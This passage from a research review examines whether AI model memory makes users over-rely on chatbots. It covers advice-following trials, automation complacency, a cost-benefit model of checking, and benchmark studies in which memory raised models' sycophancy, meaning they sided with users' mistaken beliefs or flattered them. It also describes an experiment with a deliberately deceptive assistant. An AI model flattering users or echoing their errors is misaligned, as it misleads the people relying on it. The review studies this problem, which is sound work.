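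People did not become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% of participants reported following advice that a language model had rated as high or very high stakes. The researchers did not assign the stakes, so people with serious problems may have differed in other ways. The filter they used to replace harmful replies flagged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, so following the advice was seldom dangerous in this study.

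Luettgau and colleagues suggest that 4.1 points may be a lower bound, because commercial assistants can draw on tens or hundreds of conversations. That is plausible, but more information does not always increase an assistant's influence. The survey profile in the Google DeepMind trial covered much of a person's life, and people who received advice based on it were at first less willing to act on that advice. In the British experiment, the model had people's answers to questions about the problem under discussion. A memory's relevance to the question may matter more than how much the assistant remembers, although the two trials also differed in their instructions and in how they measured advice-following.

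### When the assistant contradicts experts

In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, following the assistant meant abandoning a recommendation from experts, whereas people who take relationship advice from a chatbot are often not rejecting anyone else's advice. Participants decided on the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after the assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The table gives the results for each combination of tone and tailoring, where "warm" means that the assistant added praise and emojis.

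| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding both tailoring and warmth did not make it more persuasive.

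Across the four versions, 166 of the 291 people who had first approved the budget (57%) changed their minds. Some might have switched because someone asked them again, as the experiment had no group that decided twice without meeting the assistant. But random changes of mind would have gone in both directions, and only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget later approved it. The assistant's arguments probably caused most of the switching.

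Across the warm and neutral versions combined, 55% of initial approvers switched with tailoring and 59% without it, no detectable difference. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 percentage points lower with tailoring to 8 points higher, so the experiment could also have missed an effect as small as the one in the British trial. The result is still consistent with large experiments on political persuasion in which personalization added little.

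Tailoring changed people's confidence but not their decisions. A person whose confidence falls from 67 to 62 may still be on the same side of the threshold she uses to decide. The scenario was also fictional, and a wrong choice had no consequences for participants. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalization in AI-assisted decisions, cites an experiment that found a similar gap between opinions and behavior. Radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

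Yazan and colleagues also found that frequent chatbot users trusted the assistant more but were not detectably more likely to side with it. Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted its competence and honesty less, yet were more likely to follow its argument. A company that used trust questionnaires to find the users most at risk of deferring to its assistant might therefore pick the wrong people.

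This experiment resembles accumulated memory less than the other two do, because its tailoring consisted mainly of analogies to a job, field of study or hobby that the participant had just stated. An analogy to gardening does not make an argument about flood sensors more relevant to a gardener's life. An assistant that remembers a user's flooded basement could make a more persuasive argument, but no participant in this experiment received one of that kind.

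### How reassuring are the null results?

These trials are somewhat reassuring. The Google DeepMind researchers assigned memory at random, fixed the number of sessions and lost few participants. Their participants discussed personal matters and noticed that the chatbot knew them. If merely being remembered made people much more deferential, at least one of the main outcomes should have shown it. None did, and where willingness to take advice differed most clearly, it was lower with memory. A large immediate effect of memory on reliance now looks unlikely, at least for text chatbots that use their memory discreetly.

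The main argument for discounting the results is that the trial was short. Its five sessions of 15 to 20 minutes totaled less than two hours, and the chatbot had something to remember in only four of them. By contrast, the ChatGPT users whose records Dash and colleagues studied each had at least 100 conversations. If memory raised willingness to act on advice by an extra 0.02 points per session, a five-day trial would be very unlikely to detect it. Over 100 sessions, the increase would reach two points on a seven-point scale. There is no particular reason to expect such steady growth, but the trial cannot rule it out.

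Longer use could also reduce deference. An assistant with many memories is more likely to bring up something outdated or wrong, and users who catch such mistakes may become more careful. People may also stop noticing that the assistant remembers them. We therefore can't assume that a year of use has the same effect as a week, only larger.

The scripted topics are a more serious limitation, because they probably reduced how much memory could help. The subject changed each day, so what someone said about showing affection on Tuesday might have had little bearing on the boundaries she discussed on Wednesday. Outside the laboratory, people return to the same problem. If a user has spent three weeks discussing whether to leave her job, the assistant can recall her salary, her manager's behavior and her earlier doubts. Its advice may then be much better than a stranger's, but also harder to dismiss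 when it is wrong. None of the three experiments tested that situation.

A trial could test whether people follow advice more when the assistant remembers them. Participants would bring their own ongoing problems to the assistant for several months, and researchers would occasionally insert harmless errors into advice that draws on what it remembers about them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 4.1 points in the British experiment, researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group, roughly five times as many as Google DeepMind had.

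## Do people check answers less as they get used to an assistant?

The trials of advice-taking recorded whether people accepted an assistant's answers, but not how they checked them. A new user might look up half of what a chatbot tells her and, a year later, almost nothing. Checking less is a sensible way to save time if the chatbot has proved reliable, but it is complacency if the chatbot's error rate warrants more checking. Psychologists were studying complacency in people who supervise machines long before chatbots existed, and they found that it can set in within half an hour.

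### Why people stop watching steady machines

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two laboratory experiments that produced lapses of this kind. In these experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten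 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so the result suggests that consistency itself, and not only high quality, makes people stop watching. Competing work also mattered, since participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

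Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and similarly concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who stops watching a gauge may have turned to something that seems to need her attention more.

People often use chatbots under similar conditions, for example to get a figure for a report due in ten minutes. But an automated monitor runs continuously, so its operator can miss a failure while looking elsewhere. A chatbot gives its answer at a definite moment, and the user can then check it if she is willing to take the time. Checking can therefore be treated as a decision about whether the benefit is worth the time.

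### When is an answer worth checking?

Let *p* be the user's estimate of the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of checking. If a check always catches an error in time, checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and that acting on a wrong one does damage that takes an hour to repair. Checking then saves time on average if more than 2/60, or 3.3%, of answers are wrong. A new user believes that the assistant gets 8% of answers wrong, so she checks them. After some months of good service, her estimate has fallen to 3% and she stops, although the true rate is 5% and checking would still save her time.

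| Error rate | Expected loss per unchecked answer | Cost of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (her first estimate) | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 5% (the true rate) | 3.0 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 3% (her later estimate) | 1.8 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

Checking all 100 answers would take her 200 minutes, and checking none will lose her about 300. Her later estimate is closer to the truth than her first, but it leads to the wrong decision because it falls on the other side of the threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile.

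Even a careful user can underestimate an assistant's error rate. If the true rate is 5%, 36% of users will see no errors in their first 20 answers (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and some of them will conclude that the assistant is better than it is. A user who stops checking also loses her main source of information about the error rate. If she never notices half of the errors, because she doesn't trace the wasted time back to the assistant, it will seem to her to be wrong only 2.5% of the time. That is below the threshold at which she would check, so her experience gives her no reason to start again.

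Users can also check too much. If the true error rate were 1%, a user who kept checking everything would spend 200 minutes per 100 answers to avoid losing about 60 minutes to errors. We therefore can't tell whether a decline in checking is complacency without knowing how often the assistant is wrong and how serious its errors are.

How likely an error must be to justify checking an answer depends heavily on the stakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up a case takes minutes, and a fabricated one can do serious damage, so even a very small chance of error would have justified checking.

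Ibrahim and colleagues also discuss earlier models of reliance that include a third consideration, how likely the user thinks she is to be right without help. Unlike someone new to the subject, a user who knows it has her own answer to compare with the assistant's, and a disagreement may prompt her to look further.

Limited time and attention also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may default to the model's output when a task demands more than they can process. In the example, a competing task raises *C*. If interrupting other work makes a two-minute check take five minutes, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 8.3%, and even the newcomer who expects 8% of answers to be wrong would skip the check. A busy person may therefore stop checking without trusting the assistant any more than before.

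### Does checking decline with use?

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in how people checked answers within a single sitting. It analyzes 8,253 answers from 917 Prolific participants in the United States and Britain. The questions were about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. In each of three rounds, participants received three questions and three YouTube videos that contained the answers.

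The researchers randomly assigned some participants to work from the videos alone. The others could also question an assistant, built on Google's Gemini, that had access to the videos. For some of them, the assistant was meant to be accurate throughout. For the rest, it was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but incorrect answers in the third. The videos were either under a minute or one to five minutes long.

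People with an assistant used it more as the rounds went on. From the first round to the third, 15% more participants asked it without watching the relevant part of short videos, and 17% more did so with long ones. The proportion who watched the relevant part and did not ask the assistant fell by 10% and 6%, respectively.

Most people who relied on the assistant accepted what it said when it began to deceive them. When participants answered without watching the relevant part of the video, only about 20% of their answers were correct. Their average confidence in their answers stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

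A minority did become more careful. With short videos, people went to the video after asking the assistant for 15.7% of questions when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. The deceptive assistant also saved people less time, and on short videos its users took 1.5% longer than people with no assistant. This suggests that some became suspicious and spent longer checking. Nobody had told them that anything was wrong, so some must have noticed implausible answers.

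It is harder to say whether the participants had become complacent. When the assistant was helpful, people who skipped the relevant part of the video were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than people who watched it for short videos, and 8.3 points less accurate for long ones. Without an assistant, the gaps were about 30 and 37 points. Asking a helpful assistant was a reasonable way to save time, especially since the participants were paid for their time and probably had little to lose from a wrong answer. The assistant then started giving wrong answers more than 90% of the time, a far more drastic failure than a user would normally see.

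Møller and colleagues say that participants accepted false answers partly because they had come to trust the assistant in earlier rounds. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it, because no group used the deceptive assistant in the first round. Newcomers might have believed it just as readily. Participants could also have turned to the assistant more often because they had learned the interface. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people accept false answers than that they do so because they are used to an assistant.

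The evidence over longer periods is much thinner. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants in successive waves. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. Treating the first and last waves as separate groups gives a rough 95% interval of about zero to 1.6 points for the rise in the reliability rating.

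The paper also reports declining confidence in verification, but the decline appears to be from easier problems to harder ones, not from earlier waves to later ones. Participants worked on four math problems, beginning with a simple percentage and ending with a linear optimization. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of participants who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right. The share who thought they could prove their solution was correct was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it was.

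Some of that gap may be an artifact, since only people who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about belief and proof. Still, it complicates the checking model. Errors are more likely on hard problems, which makes checking more valuable, but checking those problems also takes more effort or is beyond the user's ability. People may therefore check least in some of the cases where they most need to.

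When asked how they approached difficult problems, 3 of 21 participants in the first wave and 12 of 23 in the last chose a sequence that included both the internet and ChatGPT, so ChatGPT had not simply replaced other sources. Nine of those 12 put the internet before ChatGPT, so they may have been gathering background rather than checking its answer. Hümmer and colleagues relied on volunteers, had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests, and the people taking part changed between waves. Their study documents heavier use of AI at one institution, but it does not show whether anyone there came to check less.

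### Is checking a matter of trust or of habit?

People who trust a chatbot more may not check its answers less. In a survey of 153 people, nearly all of them frequent chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found a correlation of 0.01 between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). This challenges the idea that familiarity reduces checking by increasing trust. About 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. Several said they always check, even when they expect the answer to be right. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which a careful writer does without first deciding that the draft is bad.

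When asked what they always verify, 68% of respondents chose facts, 52% chose numbers and 37% chose creative ideas. This fits the checking model, since a wrong number in a report usually does more harm than a weak suggestion for a party theme, and numbers are also easier to look up.

The near-zero correlation between trust and checking could hide a real relationship. Pyae measured each with a single question, and such measures are noisy. If each had a reliability of 0.6 (the share of the variation in answers that is not noise), a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as −0.12, which is also the figure Pyae obtained after removing five people who had given the same answer to every question. Two opposite effects might also cancel out. Trust may lead people to check less, while checking and finding the answers right may lead them to trust the chatbot more.

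The survey also relies on self-reports, and most respondents were young students in technical subjects who know they are supposed to check. In the video experiment, people went on from the assistant to the video for 8% to 16% of questions. They had less at stake than someone using a chatbot for coursework, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to raise doubts about the survey's 67% figure.

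In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), who also ran the flood-barrier experiment, recorded what people did instead of asking them. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

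Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on the person, including their prior trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Participants with greater trust tended to check less. Some checked regardless of the question, and others never saw a need to. These results contradict Pyae's finding about trust, and I would give more weight to logged behavior than to a survey question. But both studies suggest that checking is partly a stable personal habit. If so, people who have the habit may be slow to lose it, and a run of good answers will make no difference to people who never checked.

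The experiment took place in one sitting, and participants arrived with different levels of trust, so it cannot show whether trust built through use would have the same effect. Participants also earned ten pence per question answered, which gave them little financial reason to spend time checking. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so never checking it was a much worse decision than never checking an ordinary assistant.

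Less checking does not always lead to worse results. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT to choose among several options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, but performed about as well. In another experiment they cite, people answered medical questions, and those who had an AI's answers checked less and were less accurate than those without AI.

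A check is also useful only if it catches the error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search did not. The participants chose their own sources, so this may reflect who they were more than how well each source worked. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile at an error rate of 5%, but only if it catches more than two-thirds of errors. A user whose checks mostly miss errors might be right to stop checking, although it would be better to find a more reliable way to check.

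### Would memory make people check less?

No published experiment appears to vary whether an assistant remembers its users and directly measure how often they check its answers, though a wider search might find one. *Tailored to you* comes closest. Its over-reliance task recorded which suggestions people accepted, but someone who rejected an impossible suggestion might have looked it up or already known it was impossible.

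The research on complacency applies more directly to repeated use than to memory. People in the flight simulation stopped watching because the system performed steadily while they had other work to do, and the same can happen with an assistant that remembers nothing from one day to the next. Competence ratings in the relationship trial rose with or without memory, so if people check less as they come to see an assistant as more competent, checking would probably decline either way.

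Memory could further reduce checking by giving users misleading evidence of accuracy. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the different things a system does. A user whose trust is functionally specific might rely on an assistant to remember her medication but not to know whether it is safe to take with a new one. Recalling the medication shows that the assistant has stored a fact about her, but is little evidence that its pharmacology is accurate.

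Suppose that an assistant is wrong in 1% of its statements about a user and 9% of its statements about the rest of the world. The user recognizes mistakes about herself immediately but discovers the others only by looking them up. If she judges the assistant by the mistakes she can see, she will put its error rate at 1%, well below the 3.3% threshold, and stop checking. She will then lose an average of 5.4 minutes for each unchecked statement about the world, although checking it would take only two.

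Tailored answers may also be harder to check. Anyone can look up the usual dose of a common painkiller, but there may be no single source for checking advice that accounts for a user's kidney disease, age and three other prescriptions. If checking such advice takes six minutes instead of two, and an error still loses the user an hour, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises to 10%. A user who correctly estimated the error rate at 9% would then have reason to skip the check. For medical advice, the loss could be far greater than an hour, which would make checking worthwhile.

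People sometimes judge advice by the reasons given for it. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it justified the advice badly. Reading the justification is an easy way to check advice, but it might work less well when the assistant remembers details about the user. If the assistant correctly mentions her salary and her quarrel with her manager, its argument may seem well supported even if its claim about employment law is false.

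Memory could instead make people more careful. If an assistant asks about a job the user left in March, she will notice the mistake, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that outdated memories are still fairly common. In the flight simulation, people watched a routine more closely when its reliability changed. Obvious memory errors might similarly remind users that the assistant can be wrong. It is unknown whether they would then check its claims about the world or only correct its notes about them.

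## Does memory make the assistant agree with its user too readily?

Memory could make an assistant's answers worse, which would cause more mistakes even if users trusted the assistant and checked its answers exactly as before. The main worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror its user at the expense of accuracy or candor, because storing a user's opinions gives the assistant more of them to agree with.

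Suppose an assistant answers 10 of every 100 questions wrongly and its user accepts 60% of the wrong answers, so she accepts six wrong answers. If memory raises the number of wrong answers to 15 and her acceptance rate to 70%, she accepts 10.5 on average. The table shows how much each change contributes to the increase in this invented case.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Errors accepted if she accepts 60% | Errors accepted if she accepts 70% |
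|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 9 | 10.5 |

Lower accuracy alone adds three errors, while higher acceptance alone adds one. A trial that gives everyone the same wrong answers, as Google DeepMind's paperclip task did, can detect only a change in acceptance.

Sycophantic errors may also be unusually hard to catch. A user who has an answer in mind may look further if the assistant disagrees, but if it repeats her mistake, nothing prompts her to check. The switch fraction would not capture these errors either, because it counts only cases where the user and the assistant disagreed at first.

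OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2025, the company withdrew a ChatGPT update soon after release because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. Researchers have since tested directly whether memory increases sycophancy.

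### Advice based on two weeks of conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked the researchers' chatbot the questions they would normally ask a language model. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, and the students sent it an average of 90 messages each, on subjects including coursework, cooking and stress.

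The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all ten. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from those conversations.

Jain and colleagues tested for agreement sycophancy, meaning overly agreeable or flattering replies that protect the user's positive self-image. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Because there were thousands of replies, they had another model, GPT-4o, classify them. On a sample of 300, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Random mistakes by GPT-4o would tend to shrink the differences between conditions,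 but mistakes that depended on a reply's style could create a difference, for example if it overlooked mild criticism in a warm, personal reply.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
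| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are in percentage points, so adding a memory profile raised the share of replies in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault from about 30% to roughly 75%. The 75% is approximate because the estimates come from a regression that also accounts for students' gender and politics. The result for Llama 4 Scout is less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish when given 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers had to exclude those.

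In three of the models, the profiles had a much larger effect than the full conversations, which is odd because a profile contains less information. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instructions may matter more than the information. They supplied each profile with a prompt telling the model to personalize its reply, and that prompt might make a model more supportive. The Google DeepMind trial had a similar problem, since its personalized chatbots also had different instructions. Giving the models the same prompt with a stranger's profile would have helped separate the effect of the instructions from that of the information.

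Some of the increase did not depend on personal information. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated, computer-generated conversations, sycophantic replies rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. For the first two models, those increases were close to the effect of the students' own conversations.

The study also measured perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference. But explanations matched a student's politics more closely when the model had guessed those politics more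 accurately. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the student rated the guess very accurate than when the model declined to guess. Part of this difference may come from students who rated everything generously, since the same students rated both the guesses and the explanations.

Perspective sycophancy is harder to call an error. A government could adopt many different immigration policies, and a model that picks one the user would like has not stated anything false. Still, a user who asks about politics every week might hear mostly her own side's views without knowing it.

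### What a memory leaves out

Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because they could not test the memory features of commercial assistants directly. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested three commercial memory systems that developers can add to any model: Mem0, MemOS and Zep.

They began with 598 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each, they had one language model play a user with a mistaken belief and another play an assistant that politely corrected it. The user held firm. The researchers then put the question to a third model, which received either the full conversation, the memories that one of the systems had extracted from it, or nothing. Their measure of sycophancy is

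P(answer matches the user's mistake | answer was right with no context),

the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's mistaken one. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

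Memory did little harm to GPT-5.2 on scientific questions, but on moral questions Mem0 reduced its accuracy to 55.7%, when guessing would have scored 50%. The other four models showed the same contrast. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 went from 16.2% to 69.8%.

The full conversation also contained the user's mistake, so the mistake alone cannot explain the increase. Bensal and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into short notes. Mem0 takes notes mainly on what the user said, so it records her belief and drops the assistant's correction. When the researchers made the assistant firmly critical instead of supportive, sycophancy with Mem0 barely changed on moral questions (42.1% against 43.7%). With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, it fell from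 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted her mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Replacing the extracted notes with a summary of both sides also reduced sycophancy considerably.

On moral questions, sycophancy was also higher when the prompt presented the material as memories. It was 12.6% when the model received the conversation with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as memories. With extracted notes, it was 27.7% with the minimal prompt and 31.2% with the memory prompt.

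The researchers used scenarios in which people had largely agreed about the right action, anticipating the objection that deferring to a user on a moral question respects her values. But a model that receives a note about what someone believes, followed by a question about how to act, could reasonably interpret the question as being about how to act on that belief. This ambiguity may help explain why the moral results are so much worse than the scientific ones.

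Memory also helped when the user was right. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 corrected about 87% of the moral answers and 38% of the scientific answers that it had first gotten wrong. Whether memory does more good than harm depends on how often the user is right and how often the model is wrong without it. With no context, GPT-5.2 already answered about 95% of the moral questions correctly. With Mem0, it would lose about 39 correct answers per 100 if the user were always wrong, and gain only four or five if the user were always right. The user would have to be right about nine times in ten for the gains to offset the losses. On the scientific questions, where GPT-5.2 started at 88%, being right a little less than half the time would be enough.

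These figures are rough because they depend on the assumption that the user is no more likely to be wrong on questions that are hard for the model, and because GPT-5.2 got only about ten moral questions wrong to begin with. Still, they suggest that a stored opinion helps most where the user has information the model lacks, such as how her own equipment behaves, and does the most harm where the model was already reliable.

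The experiment was also designed to be difficult for the model, since every question was about the thing the user had been wrong about. In ordinary use, most stored notes are irrelevant to most questions, so the percentages don't measure how often memory makes an answer worse in practice.

### Irrelevant memories and accurate ones

An assistant may also use memories it should have ignored. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of over-personalization: bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving nearly the same reply to different questions, and sycophancy. They wrote 1,700 test items based on long conversation histories for 20 users and tried six models with four ways of supplying memory. Every combination scored 26% to 61% worse than the same model without memory.

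These totals somewhat exaggerate the problem. A model with no memory can hardly mention irrelevant facts about its user, so it automatically scores almost perfectly on that part of the test. More than half of the items test repetition, which may annoy users but does not mislead them.

In the sycophancy tests, memory made both models worse at resisting factual mistakes in the questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory but only 38 to 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Memory also made models worse at rejecting events that had never happened, although a stored record of past conversations should help with that. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 on those questions without memory and 14 to 17 with it. The researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement, so the scores show how models behave under pressure to agree.

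Part of the difficulty is that memory systems rarely return nothing. Hu and colleagues found that the systems still retrieved many entries when a question had no connection to anything the user had discussed before. The models they analyzed also gave more than twice as much attention to the retrieved text as to the question, even after adjusting for length. (Attention here is a quantity inside the model that controls how much each piece of text contributes to the next step of processing. It is an imperfect guide to what determined the answer.)

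A wrong belief in a relevant memory can cause an error more directly. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and who later asks whether it is. When the researchers added memories of this kind to factual questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

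Accurate memories can also make an assistant agree too readily, so removing false ones would not solve the whole problem. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions whose memories were both accurate and relevant. Adding the memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. In one of their examples, the user is a cardiologist who prefers treatment A for a patient, but the evidence about that patient supports treatment B. Her profession is a good reason to answer in technical language, but not to recommend treatment A.

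The percentages in this test are consistent with a sample of only 75 questions, which came from benchmarks designed to catch models misusing memory. The result is good evidence that accurate memories can mislead a model, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

Results also differ considerably between models. The students' profiles did not sway GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.2 often deferred to stored moral opinions. This difference may come more from the tests than from the models, because the students' profiles had nothing to do with the Reddit disputes, whereas the notes in the other test stated an opinion about the very question being asked. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models than those studied, and these may be more or less likely to defer to a remembered opinion.

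### How people respond to agreement

The evidence suggests that people trust an assistant that always agrees with them, so user distrust is unlikely to curb sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that sycophancy is common even without memory. It tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

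The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest talked to one that did not endorse it. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot 0.43 points higher on competence and 0.45 points higher on integrity, and were 0.61 points more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

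In another of the experiments, participants trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to people's stated willingness to return, and the researchers did not track whether they did. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference in trust may reflect lower trust in a chatbot that had criticized people.

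In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many users therefore seem to choose agreement for the experience of the conversation, and a company that offers a choice of personalities should not expect most people to pick the candid one.

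In a three-week study by the same researchers, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of the three assistants or used none. Compared with the neutral assistant's users, the sycophantic assistant's users felt more understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. Their willingness to consult the assistant was also 0.37 points closer to their willingness to consult friends and family, on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The conversations were all about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep, so the differences might be smaller in everyday conversation.

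The assistants in this trial kept no memory between conversations, but users of both the sycophantic and the neutral versions felt increasingly understood over the weeks. This is another exposure effect, like the rising closeness ratings in the Google DeepMind trial.

The stronger intention to act on sycophantic advice is also hard to interpret as reliance. If someone plans to skip a friend's wedding and the assistant approves, she may report that she will follow its advice, though she would have stayed home anyway. The assistant influenced her by not raising doubts, and to measure that influence, researchers would need to know what she would have done after a more candid answer.

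### From memory to over-reliance

These studies support a plausible chain in which memory makes a model more agreeable, agreement makes people trust it more, and they then accept more of its mistakes. But none of them tests the whole chain. Jain et al. and Bensal et al. varied what the model remembered but did not test how its answers affected people. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. varied how much the assistant agreed with people but did not give it a memory. *Invisible saboteurs* (2026), which Ibrahim et al. cite, does connect agreement to mistakes, reporting that sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks. The missing experiment would vary memory, measure how much more the assistant agrees with its users as a result, and record whether they accept more wrong answers.

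The Google DeepMind trial gives some reason to doubt that memory makes an assistant agree too readily. Users' ratings of the chatbot's competence rose at about the same rate whether or not it had memory. If memory had made the chatbot much more agreeable, and if agreement raises trust as much as Cheng and colleagues found, users should have come to rate the version with memory as more competent. Perhaps memory did not make that chatbot more agreeable, since most of what it remembered was about what people valued and how they had been hurt, and little of that can be factually wrong.

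People might also react differently to agreement that comes from memory, depending on whether they remember sharing the opinion. A user who recognizes her own opinion from last month may give the agreement little weight, as she would if a friend repeated it back. If she has forgotten mentioning it, she may mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

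## Does memory itself make people attached to an assistant?

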